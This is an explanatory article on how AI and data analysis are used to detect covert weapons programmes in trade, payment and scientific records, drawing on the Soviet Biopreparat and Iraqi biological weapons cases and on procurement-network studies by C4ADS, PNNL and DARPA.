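# Using AI to detect prohibited activity hidden in ordinary commercial and scientific data

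## Why prohibited work can look like ordinary work

Governments, researchers and private groups use artificial intelligence (AI) to search trade records, payments, scientific papers, satellite images and sensor data for signs of prohibited work, especially secret weapons programmes. The search is hard because the people who run these programmes buy ordinary goods, employ ordinary scientists and use ordinary buildings. Any signs they leave are mixed in with millions of records of innocent business. The problem is worst in biology, where weapons research and medical research need much the same equipment and training. The largest known case there is the Soviet biological weapons programme.

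### Biopreparat

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which bans biological weapons but has no verification system or inspectors. In 1973 and 1974 the Soviet leadership set up and funded an organisation later called Biopreparat. Officially, its institutes and factories belonged to civilian biotechnology and the pharmaceutical industry. According to *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999), its main purpose was to hide weapons research, development and production that the Ministry of Defence had previously kept in its own establishments. Davis, who had worked on the Soviet programme for British defence intelligence, counted 52 sites and probably at least 50,000 staff. He put civilian work at not much more than 15% of the activity at any site. That figure can hardly be right for every site, because the 52 include garages, workshops and some front establishments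 that did legitimate work, but it suggests that civilian work was a small part of the whole.

Outsiders could see much of the Soviet biological weapons program's activity. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes two government orders. A top secret order in 1971 gave priority to biotechnology for military use and created Biopreparat. A 1974 order promoted biotechnology in medicine, agriculture and industry, so there was already a civilian explanation when a new institute opened or recruited microbiologists.

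The CIA's *Soviet Program for Development of New BCW Agents* (1985), a once secret memorandum on biological and chemical warfare, draws heavily on what Soviet institutions published. CIA analysts knew that one council coordinated biotechnology at more than 200 institutions, and they counted more than 75 institutes and universities with research in genetic engineering or related fields. They believed, correctly, that some of the growth in Soviet biotechnology supported weapons work, but they conceded that their data did not conclusively tie the testing they had documented to the new programme. The count reflected a scientific boom, but the analysts could not tell from it which institutes worked on weapons.

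In 1979, anthrax broke out in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military biological facility. Soviet officials blamed natural causes such as tainted meat. According to the National Security Archive, an American publisher of declassified documents, US analysts went back to satellite images from that spring after reports of the outbreak reached the West, and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the military compound. Nobody had noticed these signs until analysts knew where and when to look.

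The programme finally came to light in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described it. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, uses internal Soviet papers to trace what followed. The British and American ambassadors protested in Moscow in May 1990. In August the Soviet foreign minister was still telling his American counterpart that the country had no biological weapons. After long negotiation, a British and American team visited four sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious than before.

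Davis was on that team. In Frontline's *Dr. Christopher Davis*, an interview for the American documentary series, he recalled a steel chamber with a badly dented door. He took the dents as evidence of explosive tests. His hosts said that workmen had used a hammer to make the door fit, which he knew was absurd. Scientists at another site had a plausible explanation for their model of how airborne particles drift over terrain and towns. They said it was a tool for tracking pollution from chimneys. Davis was sure that they had built it for weapons work, but he granted that it could be used to track pollution.

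In *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, Cross and Carus (2025) write that US agencies grossly underestimated the Soviet effort before Pasechnik, and they cite a former head of the US National Intelligence Council who called this the most significant American intelligence failure of the Cold War. Davis gave a more favourable account, telling Frontline that by the middle to late 1980s he and his colleagues firmly believed in a substantial secret programme and knew "quite a lot of the bones". He had an interest in having been right, but the 1985 memorandum supports his main point that analysts suspected the programme existed. They did not recognise its size, and they could not produce evidence strong enough to put to a sceptical government.

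### Terms

A *covert activity* is prohibited work that its operators conceal, usually inside or beside lawful work. A *cover activity* is the lawful work that hides the covert activity or explains its purchases, staff and buildings. At Biopreparat, the weapons programme was the covert activity, and the real but small output of civilian biotechnology was the cover. Good cover also helps after suspicion arises because, as Davis pointed out, a host who claims to do commercial work can cite commercial secrecy and refuse to show it to inspectors.

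Goods, skills or research are *dual use* if they serve both lawful and prohibited ends. The pollution model is one example, and Iraq's biological weapons programme is a plainer one. Davis writes that the Iraqis finished their main production plant quickly by taking equipment from nominally civilian facilities such as vaccine plants. Builders of nuclear weapons also buy dual-use goods, and a good part of the work on detection consists of following those purchases. Cross and Carus therefore overstate the contrast between the two fields when they call biological weapons research "almost indistinguishable" from legitimate civilian science but say that nuclear technology points unambiguously to weapons. Biology does, however, lack an equivalent of the nuclear test, which is visible to the world.

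A *trace* is an observable effect of an activity, such as a shipment, a paper, a payment, a heat pattern, or the trucks at Sverdlovsk. To tell whether a trace is unusual, an analyst needs a *baseline*, a model of what ordinary activity looks like at a given place and time. It may be as simple as an average of last year's imports or as complex as a neural network trained on millions of shipments. An *anomaly* is an observation that is unlikely under the baseline, whether or not prohibited activity caused it.

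An anomaly may be innocent if it appears only because the data were compared with the wrong baseline. In 1970, some months after President Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme, a US Army journal for commanders ran an article speculating about future biological weapons. Zilinskas thinks Soviet generals probably took it as a sign of American policy, because a Soviet military journal would almost never have printed such a piece without official approval. He infers this from Soviet habits and has no document in which a general says so. If he is right, the article looked suspicious to the generals because they judged it by Soviet publishing norms.

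Conversely, a covert activity may produce no anomaly. A Biopreparat institute that hired microbiologists and ordered laboratory equipment around 1980 would have been doing the same as dozens of legitimate Soviet institutes. Comparing the Soviet Union with other countries would not have helped much either, since the CIA memorandum describes Soviet biotechnology as growing much as it had in the West, two to four years behind. The Soviet Union really was catching up, and the institute's purchases would have looked like part of that.

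A detector is any procedure that gives each case a score. It raises an *alarm* when the score passes a set threshold, and an alarm becomes a *lead* only when an analyst judges it worth investigating. Suppose a program compares what every biology institute in a country buys with what it publishes, and marks the 20 with the widest gap. An analyst finds that 18 of them have moved into new buildings, taken on factory contracts or published late. The other two have no explanation, so they become leads, though both may still be innocent. Where real cases are very rare, most alarms will have innocent causes.

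*Monitoring* means collecting and analysing information about what a party does. A state can do it alone, from a distance and without permission. *Verification* is the agreed process by which parties to a treaty judge whether its terms are kept, and it needs consent, rules and usually some access. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes how nuclear arms control combines the two. States without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material and where they keep it, and international inspectors check the declarations on site. For secret facilities, the inspectors rely partly on tips from monitoring by national intelligence agencies.

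The earlier version of this system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to find undeclared ones, most famously in Iraq. Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest later version, although an undetected programme would not be counted. The BWC has no equivalent of either version. Its members can monitor each other freely, but they have no common procedure for reaching a verdict on what they see. Governments arranged the 1991 visits through private bargaining.

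### Three ways of searching

*List matching* compares records with names or items that somebody has already identified, such as a company under sanctions or a machine on an export control list. AI mostly helps with the clerical side, such as recognising one firm under several spellings or alphabets. A match is easy to explain and check, though two firms may share a name. List matching cannot find anyone who is not on the list. It would have been nearly useless against Biopreparat before Pasechnik defected in 1989, because Biopreparat's institutes had civilian names and no Western government had a full list of them. Because of his defection, the 1991 team knew which four places it wanted to see.

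*Pattern matching* looks for behaviour that resembles past cases. An analyst may write the pattern down as a rule, or a machine learning system may derive it from examples that people have labelled. For instance, a general ran Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation, and Davis saw weapons on the guardroom wall of an immunology institute, so an analyst might look for civilian laboratories with military managers or guards. This kind of search can find names that are on no list. *Detecting Proliferation Risks through Public Data*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes a project that used trade records to identify previously unknown companies that were buying sensitive technology. The US government put some of the companies found through this line of work on an export control list, which meant that list matching could then find them too.

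Pattern matching cannot find a covert activity that resembles no earlier one. This is a severe limit for biological weapons because there are so few earlier programmes to learn from. According to Cross and Carus, only about two dozen countries have organised such programmes since the beginning of the twentieth century, and most of the programmes had fewer than 100 staff. A detector trained to recognise an organisation as large as Biopreparat may be useless for finding a team of 60 in a single building.

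*Baseline search*, which engineers usually call anomaly detection, flags whatever departs from the ordinary and needs no past case. A program that compared each new image of the Sverdlovsk compound with older ones could in principle have flagged the roadblocks and trucks in the spring of 1979, before any newspaper wrote about anthrax. But it could not have identified the cause, because a fire, a chemical spill or an important visitor also brings trucks and roadblocks (the Soviet defence minister did come to the city).

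Baseline search can find a new kind of covert activity, but it also finds every innocent oddity. It misses activity that stays within the ordinary range. It also misses activity that was already under way when the baseline was built, a weakness that is easier to overlook. A model of normal Soviet biology built from records of the late 1970s would have included Biopreparat as part of what was normal.

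In practice, analysts combine these methods. They may start from a listed company, look for firms that trade in the same way, and then check which of those firms buy things their stated business does not explain. Together the methods cover more cases than any one alone, but they all miss covert activity that involves no listed names, does not resemble past cases and leaves no unusual traces.

### Why interest has grown

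Until recently, people did most of this work by reading. More of the relevant records are now digital and open to anyone. NTI points to trade data, company registries and transport logs, which can make suspicious networks visible to people outside government. AI models can also now process text and images in bulk, so a small team can go through more shipping records, foreign-language papers and satellite pictures than any staff of analysts could by hand.

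A third reason is political. In September 2025 President Trump told the United Nations that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can ...". Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, reports both enthusiasm and strong doubt among specialists. The possible uses of AI he lists include a more modest form of monitoring, which is to scan open-source information (information anyone may lawfully obtain or buy) for hints of covert biological weapons programmes.

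## Deciding which traces to look for

Before scanning open sources for hints of a weapons programme, analysts have to decide what would count as a hint. They usually start by listing the stages the programme must pass through. For each stage, they ask what the operators cannot avoid buying, building, emitting or hiring, and how often innocent people do the same. A secret uranium enrichment plant uses a lot of electricity, for example, but so does an aluminium smelter, so heavy power use is poor evidence of enrichment. Analysts compare the two rates using the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a trace is if the activity is covert than if it is innocent.

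A trace is more useful if the operators cannot avoid leaving it. Hiding the weapons that Davis saw on a guardroom wall would not have hindered Biopreparat's programme, but its managers could not have grown bacteria in bulk without feeding them.

### Acquisition path analysis

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has the best established version of this method. Its inspectors carry out checks, known as safeguards, to verify that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. The IAEA's *Development of a Safeguards approach* outlines how the agency uses acquisition path analysis to study the plausible ways a state could acquire material for a bomb.

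For an imaginary country with a research reactor, some uranium and no enrichment plant, analysts first list what the country has and what it could plausibly build. Then they map the routes from there to bomb material. The country might remove fresh fuel from the reactor's store, if the fuel is enriched enough. It might secretly irradiate extra uranium in the reactor and separate out the plutonium, or build a hidden enrichment plant and feed it with undeclared uranium. Each step of a route requires material, equipment and skilled people.

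*Developing a State-Level Safeguards Approach*, a case study, describes the next stage. For the steps along each path, the agency sets technical objectives, which are the things its inspectors need to be able to detect, such as undeclared irradiation in the reactor. The agency ranks these objectives, chooses measures to meet them, and sets performance targets. In the imaginary country, it might use cameras at the reactor and compare the reactor's operating records with its fuel. The target might be a given chance of catching misuse within a given number of months.

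The ranking is important because there are few inspectors. *Formalizing Acquisition Path Analysis for the IAEA's State-Level Concept* (Niemeyer, Listner and colleagues, 2015) describes the wider policy as an attempt to direct safeguards to the areas of greatest risk. According to an NTI count that is now some years old, the IAEA had approaches of this kind for 132 states.

The ranking also rests partly on estimates of how long each step would take a state, and those estimates are uncertain and easily biased. The analysis ends when the state has its material, so it does not cover the design or assembly of the weapon.

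### Nuclear, chemical and biological traces

Path analysis suits nuclear weapons because every route to a weapon requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and very few plants in the world make either. Many of the goods that go into such a plant are dual use, but no everyday facility resembles the plant itself. Civilian enrichment plants exist, but most governments have to declare them to the IAEA. An undeclared plant is therefore close to proof of prohibited activity, though it is difficult to find.

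Chemical weapons are harder because most of their ingredients have ordinary industrial uses, but a few compounds have none. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Security Council set up in 1991 to disarm Iraq after the Gulf War, came across one of these. Its *Note by the Secretary-General* (October 1995) reported that Iraq had admitted making 65 tonnes of a chemical "used exclusively for the production of VX", a nerve agent. That was enough to make about 90 tonnes of VX. As late as March that year, Iraq had claimed to make VX only on a laboratory scale.

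Chemical production can also leave lasting residues. *Examples of lessons learned* (2005), by UNSCOM's successor UNMOVIC, reports that inspectors found breakdown products of VX on Iraqi process equipment in 1997, about seven years after production ended. The inspectors first had to work out which plant to sample.

Biology is the hardest case, partly because germs multiply, so a programme does not need to import its agent in bulk. UNMOVIC's *Biological Weapons Programme of Iraq* (2005) records that Iraq bought 103 vials of bacteria from foreign suppliers and said it had used 13 of them.

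The equipment is no more distinctive. UNSCOM in effect drew up a path analysis for biology, running from microbes and the medium that feeds them, through fermenters and dryers, to machines for filling containers and spraying. Following that path took inspectors across the civilian economy. By October 1995, when Iraq had already admitted to having a biological weapons programme, UNSCOM was monitoring 79 biological sites there, including 35 research and university sites and 13 breweries, distilleries and dairies. It knew of only five of them that had played a significant role in the programme.

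A legitimate plant can also be converted to prohibited work and back again. In 1990 Iraq's biological weapons programme took over a factory at Al Dawrah that made vaccine against foot-and-mouth disease. The new managers put up some brick walls, suspended vaccine production and made botulinum toxin. UN inspectors visited the factory between 1991 and 1995 and, according to UNMOVIC, judged it legitimate because Iraq had not modified the original design. They did not learn about the toxin production until Iraq disclosed it.

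Cross and Carus note that researchers can describe Taiwan's secret nuclear programme at some length but have no details of the biological programme that numerous reports attribute to it. They also point out that intelligence services have overestimated some biological weapons programmes and underestimated others. In the Second World War, the Allies overrated Germany's work and seem to have had no idea of the extent of Japan's.

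Some specialists have responded by widening the list of things to watch. In *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention*, Zakaria and Naik (2025) argue that lists of dangerous pathogens give a false sense of security, because someone may now be able to turn a harmless organism into a deadly one. They propose watching for a range of indicators, including unusual outbreaks, sudden pressure on hospitals, new medical countermeasures, drastic legislation and unusual purchases by laboratories. But these things often happen for innocent reasons. During the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020, nearly every government would have triggered most of the indicators. Unusual purchases look like the most useful one, provided that somebody can say what a usual purchase is, as somebody could in Iraq.

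### Growth medium in Iraq

After the war Iraq denied having any biological weapons. In August 1991 it admitted to some military research at one site, which it later described as the work of ten people who had produced ten papers.

Inspectors were more worried about Al Hakam, a remote desert plant that Iraq said was for making animal feed from microbes. It had bunker-like buildings, air defence units around it and a weak commercial case. But samples they took there in September 1991 tested negative, and the plant had so little protection against escaping germs that they assumed nobody could be growing dangerous ones in it. They suspected that Iraq had meant to use it for weapons later. It had in fact been Iraq's main factory for biological agents. Intelligence from UN member states led inspectors to various other sites, none of which turned out to have been involved. According to UNMOVIC,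 Al Hakam was not among the sites those states named.

Evidence about growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories and factories grow microbes, advanced the case. Hospitals use small amounts of the medium to identify infections. According to press accounts relayed by the news agency JTA, the inspectors wrote to a handful of governments in December 1994 to ask about sales of biological materials to Iraq, and Israel sent copies of documents showing that a British company had sold 10 tons of medium. UNMOVIC's *The destruction, removal or rendering harmless of proscribed items and materials* (2003) confirms, without naming anyone, that the evidence included information from former suppliers.

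UNSCOM published its calculations the following April in a *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995). An Iraqi state purchasing office had imported nearly 39,000 kg of growth medium in 1988. By Iraq's own figures, all its hospitals used less than 200 kg a year. At that rate the purchase would have lasted about 195 years, but the manufacturer guaranteed it for only four or five. Even if the hospitals had used 200 kg a year for five years, about 38,000 kg would have been left over.

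Iraq replied that the medium was for hospital laboratories and that somebody had made a one-off mistake about the quantity and the packaging. This was possible, since people do make mistakes on order forms. The inspectors therefore checked other things that should have been true if Iraq's explanation were correct.

If a clerk had only got the quantity wrong, the order should still have been for roughly the right products. But Iraq had imported large amounts of only a few types of medium, and these did not include the ones that hospitals use most. Diagnostic laboratories normally buy medium in packages of 0.1 to 1 kg, because it spoils soon after opening, but this consignment came in drums of 25 to 100 kg. UNSCOM also had information about further purchases in 1989 and 1990, which a one-off mistake would not explain. And the Ministry of Health kept making its regular small purchases through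 its own import division, which it had little reason to do if it already had a large stock. It bought a few kilograms of two media only months after the other office had bought 2¼ tons of the same media.

The inspectors found about 22 tons of the medium still in storage, which left 17 tons missing. Iraq said that it had sent those 17 tons to hospitals in 1989, and that rioters had destroyed all of it after the war, along with the paperwork. By this account, no medium had gone to regions without riots, such as Baghdad. No one had resupplied the looted hospitals either, although tons of the same medium were still in storage and in good condition. Iraq produced some delivery documents but later admitted that it had "recreated" them.

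UNSCOM concluded that there was a high risk that Iraq had bought such materials to make agents for weapons, and had used part of them for that purpose. It based this on other evidence as well as the medium. The same purchasing office had bought filling machines and a dryer whose output suited weapons better than the pesticide project that Iraq gave as the reason, and had tried to order virulent strains of anthrax. The potential supplier confirmed the attempted order, which Iraq flatly denied. In June, UNSCOM repeated the conclusion in its *Ninth report of the Executive Chairman of the Special Commission* (1995), cited further documents from governments, and complained that Iraq was refusing to discuss the subject.

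On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents in quantity at Al Hakam. UNMOVIC attributes the admission to pressure from inspectors, who had been investigating, among other things, the balance of imported growth medium. Politics also played a part, since Iraq wanted the UN to lift sanctions. It had already told UNSCOM's chairman that it would take up the biological question in late June if the prospects for lifting them looked good.

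The admission was incomplete. Iraq still denied having put any agent into weapons, and UNSCOM strongly suspected that it had adjusted its new production figures to account for the missing medium. Then in August General Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Ten days after he left Baghdad, Iraq disclosed that it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. Three days after that, inspectors obtained a large cache of documents. In 1996 they took samples at Al Hakam, where Iraq said it had dumped its stocks, and laboratory analysis showed raised levels of anthrax spores. The missing medium had made the denial very hard to maintain, but the matter was settled only after a confession, a defection, and the evidence from the documents and samples.

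### Why the quantity counted for more

The medium got inspectors further than the air defence units and the bunkers did, because Iraq could explain away a suspicious feature just by giving an innocent purpose for it. When inspectors asked why the animal house at Al Hakam had such elaborate air filters, Iraq said they were there to stop animal diseases from spreading. To account for 39 tons of medium, Iraq had to say who used it, where and at what rate, and the inspectors could check each of those claims. Iraq also cleaned up Al Hakam before the inspectors arrived, but it could not alter the sales records of foreign companies.

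This worked because legitimate use in Iraq was tiny. Suppose instead that a country's vaccine and enzyme industry uses 400 tons of medium a year, and its records are accurate to within 10%. The margin of error would be 40 tons, enough to hide Iraq's entire purchase. Most known biological programmes were so small that a similar one might not show up even in a much smaller industry.

A gap in the accounts also shows that they are wrong without revealing the correct figures. UNSCOM's *Letter dated 27 January 1999* (1999) explained that the commission could not draw up a balance for Iraq's biological programme because there was "no firm basis for either side" of it. UNMOVIC (2003), in a working document dated two weeks before the American-led invasion, noted that Iraq's growth medium and fermenters would have allowed it to make far more botulinum toxin than it had declared. This was an upper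 limit on production and did not show how much Iraq still had. The Project on Defense Alternatives lists about 2,160 kg of growth medium among the items that inspectors had never accounted for.

The gap in Iraq's accounts was evidence of past production, and people who took it for evidence of a hidden stockpile were mistaken. After the invasion, a former member of the programme told the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for the weapons, that Iraq had used about 550 kg of medium it had declared lost to make undeclared anthrax between 1989 and early 1991. This is one person's account, but it fits UNMOVIC's later judgement that Iraq may have made more agent than it declared and had apparently destroyed all its bulk stocks in 1991.

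### Learning signatures from data

In Iraq, people worked out for themselves that growth medium was worth counting. Researchers have also tried to use computers to find revealing patterns, which they call signatures, in large collections of transactions.

Export control officials tend to check one record at a time, so a buyer can order the parts of a nuclear programme separately and hide them among thousands of legitimate transactions a day. *Signatures of Illicit Nuclear Procurement Networks*, from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, examines whole networks instead. It represents each network as a mathematical graph, with companies as points and shipments as lines between them, and compares graphs by their edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one into the other.

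A PNNL tool called Graphscape estimates the distance between every pair of networks in a collection, which is the number of changes needed to turn one network into the other. If one network has two suppliers shipping to a trader, who ships to a factory, and a second network is the same but has a third supplier, the distance between them is two, because the second has one more company and one more shipment. An analyst could use Graphscape to find the trading networks most like a known smuggling ring, or to check whether one company's network changed shape from one year to the next.

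The paper's abstract reports that the method can identify which networks are most alike, but it gives no count of smuggling networks found, no detection probability and no false alarm rate. The title calls the results preliminary. A network's shape alone is probably a weak signature, since many honest distributors also buy from three suppliers and sell to a factory.

*Modeling Adversarial Activity* describes a completed programme run by DARPA, the American military's research agency. DARPA assumed that anybody trying to get weapons of mass terror would make transactions that could be observed. One source of data would probably not reveal the plot, but several sources combined might. In *Seeking Weapons of Mass Terrorism in a Haystack of Big Network Data*, HRL Laboratories, a contractor, gave the example of the 2013 Boston Marathon bombs, whose components were not alarming when bought individually.

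Analysts were then using transaction data to check leads from traditional sources such as intercepted communications, according to the DARPA call for proposals quoted in Law in Action's *Mega Data to Uncover Terrorists*. DARPA wanted to use the data to raise the alarms themselves. This is much harder because the program has to start with everybody instead of a suspect.

The research needed two main steps. The first was to identify the same person or firm across several networks, such as payments, shipments and messages, and merge the networks. The second was to search the merged network for a template, a small pattern drawn up in advance. A simple template might have one person who orders chemicals, another who rents a workshop, and a third who pays them both.

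*Structural Equivalence in Subgraph Matching* (Yang, Ge and colleagues, 2023) defines a match as a way of assigning each role in the template to a different actor in the data so that every link in the template also exists between the chosen actors. The actors may have other links too. In the simple template, the chemical buyer and the workshop tenant would be interchangeable if the data recorded only who paid whom, so the program would report the same three people twice. One template in the paper, taken from biochemistry, has 11 interchangeable pairs, so each match appears in 2<sup>11</sup>, or 2,048, versions. The paper's method groups these duplicates, which speeds up the search and makes its output readable.

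Grouping does not help when the matches are different people. Yang and colleagues write that if a template for a crime ring has thousands of matches in a transaction network, any one match is likely to be a false positive, and they advise the analyst to add detail to the template. That is sensible, but each added detail assumes something about how the ring will behave, and a ring that does one thing differently will no longer match.

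Their results concern how fast and how completely a program can search. The DARPA programme required synthetic data rather than real plots, to avoid problems with privacy and secrecy. PNNL hosts one of the resulting datasets, *Synthetic Data and Graph Generation for Modeling Adversarial Activity*, which contains invented adversarial activity surrounded by noise, in versions of increasing complexity. Success on such data shows that a program can find what the dataset's designers planted, but not that real plots look the same. DARPA's page on the programme gives no detection probability or false alarm rate, and HRL Laboratories described only what its tool would be designed to do.

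The best example of a template search on real records comes from money laundering. *An Interpretable Approach to Money Laundering Detection in Transaction Graphs* (2026) searches transactions on Ethereum, a public blockchain, for pass-through patterns, in which money arrives at an address and moves on. The matching took less than two seconds on a powerful workstation. Together, the matches formed a network of 1,690 addresses and 6,781 links. Six addresses connect this network to criminal entities under American sanctions.

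This is better evidence than a planted plot, but six addresses are about 0.4% of the network, and a link to a sanctioned entity does not show what everyone else in the network was doing. The researchers also had advantages that a weapons analyst would not have. There are many known laundering cases from which to draw a template, and Ethereum publishes every transfer in a single format.

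## Finding suspect buyers in trade and payment records

Customs records are messier than a public blockchain, but many name the buyer. A bill of lading, the document that accompanies a shipment, gives the sender, the receiver and a rough description of the goods. Commercial firms collect such records from many countries and sell them. In a two-year pilot, NTI and the Center for Advanced Defense Studies (C4ADS), an American nonprofit, tested whether these records could reveal companies that buy for nuclear weapons programmes. *Signals in the Noise* (Arterburn, Dumbacher and Stoutland, 2021) reports the results.

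Arterburn and colleagues found that searching trade data for goods that need an export licence was of little use for finding new buyers, because the product codes are too broad. Nelson (2021) explains in *Improving Strategic Trade Detection and Classification through Machine Learning* that customs services record goods under tariff codes, whereas the control lists that governments publish define them by technical specifications. A controlled item may fall under any of several tariff codes, and one code may cover several controlled items along with many harmless ones. For example, the code for a valve does not record whether the valve could withstand the corrosive gas in a uranium enrichment plant.

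C4ADS therefore searched by trading partner.

### From known buyers to their suppliers and back

C4ADS first did this largely by hand for Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons and still buys foreign equipment for its weapons programme. Margolin and Bukharin (2020), in *Trick of the Trade*, began with companies that the American or Japanese government had put on export control lists. They found 55 of these known buyers in more than 4 million Pakistani trade records. They then identified 955 foreign companies that had shipped goods to at least one of the 55. Finally, they searched for other Pakistani buyers that used the same suppliers, which produced a network of 3,080 companies linked by about 36,000 shipments.

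An infographic in the 2021 report mistakenly presents the 3,080 companies as new entities of concern in Pakistan. In the original study, the number covers both Pakistani and foreign companies, including the ones the analysts started with. Without the 55 known buyers and the 955 suppliers, about 2,070 companies remain, and a company could be included in that group because it shared a single supplier with a known buyer.

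That is very weak evidence, so the analysts concentrated on 33 "central suppliers" that had each shipped to at least two known buyers. They looked at what these suppliers sold, who else bought from them, and the customers' addresses and owners. They identified 46 Pakistani companies that they judged to be high risk but that were on neither government's list.

A big distributor may supply two known buyers simply because it supplies everybody. If one Pakistani company gets 90% of its imports from central suppliers and another gets 2%, the first is much more interesting, even though both have bought from the same firms. Arterburn and colleagues therefore suggest ranking companies by how many central suppliers they use, or by the share or volume of their trade with those suppliers.

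One of the 33 was Sunton Tech, a Hong Kong electronics seller then on no government's list. According to the trade records, it had supplied at least seven Pakistani companies on the American list. It had also sent at least ten shipments to an unlisted Pakistani firm. That firm's address matched that of an organisation that, according to a 1993 German court verdict, had bought equipment for Pakistan's enrichment laboratory. The match gives an investigator somewhere to start, though it does not prove that the firm did anything wrong. The Wisconsin Project's *Sidestepping Sanctions* describes similar clues connecting two other Pakistani buyers. They had offices in the same building in Islamabad, and the owner of one had registered what was presumably the other's web domain.

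During the research, the US Commerce Department added at least six of the companies C4ADS had identified to its Entity List, so exporters need a licence to sell them specified goods. This suggests that C4ADS was looking at the right kinds of companies. The 46 companies were still unlisted when the study came out, so they may not include these six, and six out of 46 should not be treated as a success rate. The department may also have seen C4ADS's work, in which case its decisions were not an independent check.

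The department can list a company for activities that it considers contrary to American security or foreign policy interests, so a listing does not prove a crime. Margolin and Bukharin point out that outsiders can seldom tell whether a particular shipment was illegal, because export licences are not public. They also warn that their method cannot account for the buyers it missed, including any who smuggled goods past customs.

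The method requires a list of known buyers. No such list existed for India, so C4ADS used more than 40,000 public tenders and found 222 companies that had contracts with seven nuclear facilities outside IAEA inspection. These contracts were not necessarily illicit. India's and Pakistan's weapons programmes were already public knowledge, and C4ADS was only trying to identify their suppliers. Margolin and Bukharin expect unknown programmes to be much harder to detect. A government hiding a biological weapons programme would be unlikely to publish tenders for it, and its buyers might not be on any list.

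### Recognising a known buyer under another name

The search through Pakistani records was laborious, partly because customs data are full of inconsistent names. A company called Big Technology Electronics Co., Ltd. may appear as Big Tech Electric, and a simple search for its full name will miss it. NTI and C4ADS trained a model to catch such cases using other details in the record, such as the address, the goods and the trading partners.

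The model was a *random forest*, a collection of decision trees. A decision tree sorts records through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the supplier is in Hong Kong and whether the shipment weighs less than 50 kg. A single tree easily fits chance patterns in its training data, so the computer builds many trees, each from a random sample of the records and a random selection of their features, and classifies each record by a majority vote of the trees.

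Training normally requires both positive and negative examples, but the analysts had only positive ones, the shipments matched by name to known buyers. They could not treat the rest as negative examples, because those included the shipments they wanted to find. *Positive-unlabelled learning* methods handle this situation by treating the matched shipments as positive examples and the rest as unknown.

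In one common version, the model learns to tell labelled records from unlabelled ones, and the analyst corrects for the missing labels. Suppose name matching catches 80% of the known buyers' shipments. If the model gives a new shipment a 60% chance of belonging to the labelled group, the chance that it comes from a known buyer is 0.6 / 0.8, or 75%. This correction assumes that the labelled shipments are a fair sample of all the known buyers' shipments. That is reasonable if the names differ because of careless typing, but much less so if a buyer deliberately changes its name, address and suppliers together.

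The pilot's model found about 12,000 additional shipments by known buyers, roughly doubling the number that analysts could attribute to them. In one weekly batch of 6,179 new shipments, it flagged 46 (coincidentally also the number of high-risk companies). Analysts reviewed these in about an hour and found two false alarms and several shipments that manual screening had missed. They also noticed that one ship had carried several of the flagged shipments, so they examined its other cargo and circulated a report within two days of the goods' arrival.

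Two errors in 46 is a very good result, but the analysts only had to decide whether a shipment belonged to a company already on a list, which is fairly easy. It is much harder to establish that an unlisted company buys for a weapons programme, and Arterburn and colleagues say the model does not do well at finding new companies. This is not surprising, since a new company has no labelled shipments for the model to learn from. Arterburn and colleagues do not report how many known buyers' shipments remained among the 6,133 that the model passed over.

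Language models are now very good at linking records of the same person or company. Smith, Sesodia and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSanctions Pairs*, assembled 755,540 pairs of records from 293 sources, including sanctions lists and company registries. Most of the labels came from analysts who had judged whether the two records described the same thing. Smith and colleagues scored each system with a measure called F1, which combines its precision *P* (the share of its claimed matches that are right) with its recall *R* (the share of true matches that it finds):

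F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

An existing matcher built on hand-chosen comparisons scored 91.3%, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 99.0%. The existing matcher found 99.4% of the true matches, but more than 15% of the matches it declared were wrong. For example, it gave a near-maximum match score to two men called Khalid Mehmood on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons, although they had different fathers and different identity numbers. A bank that relied on such a match might turn away the wrong customer.

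The F1 scores make both systems look better than they are, because about 77% of the pairs were true matches and a program that always answered yes would have scored 87%. The language models still had trouble with names in different alphabets, and Smith and colleagues did not test deliberate evasion. The 99% figure is therefore a poor guide to how well a model would recognise a company trying to avoid a match.

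### Finding buyers who are on no list

To find new companies, NTI and C4ADS used an *autoencoder*, a neural network that compresses each record into a few numbers and then rebuilds the record from them. It rebuilds a record accurately if it was trained on many similar ones. The *reconstruction error* measures how far the rebuilt record is from the original. One way to calculate it is to square the difference between each original figure and the rebuilt one, then add up the squares.

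Suppose ordinary machine parts cost about $10 a kilogram. A network that can keep only one number per shipment might keep the weight and multiply it by ten to get the value. It would rebuild a 100 kg shipment worth $1,000 almost perfectly, but if the 100 kg were worth $50,000, it would get at least one of the two figures badly wrong. A real network does the same with many more features, so large errors can reveal odd combinations even when each feature is ordinary by itself.

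The engineers trained the network on one country's trade, leaving out shipments by companies with reported links to its weapons programme. Then they ran all 4.3 million rows through it. Analysts looked for unfamiliar shipments with errors about as large as those of the known buyers. This produced 50 alarms for review, which NTI and C4ADS call "leads". During the project, the US government listed at least four of the companies that the model had flagged.

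One company it found was about half an hour from a research laboratory and an enrichment plant. Investigators found nothing about the company's business online or in company registries. It had imported lathes, chemical scrubbers, heat exchangers, valves and measuring devices, some types of which are export-controlled. The search through suppliers had missed the company because it had no recorded trade with companies that analysts already associated with weapons programmes. The US later took action against two of the company's foreign suppliers for proliferation. That makes the company more suspicious, but it could still be an ordinary engineering firm with no website.

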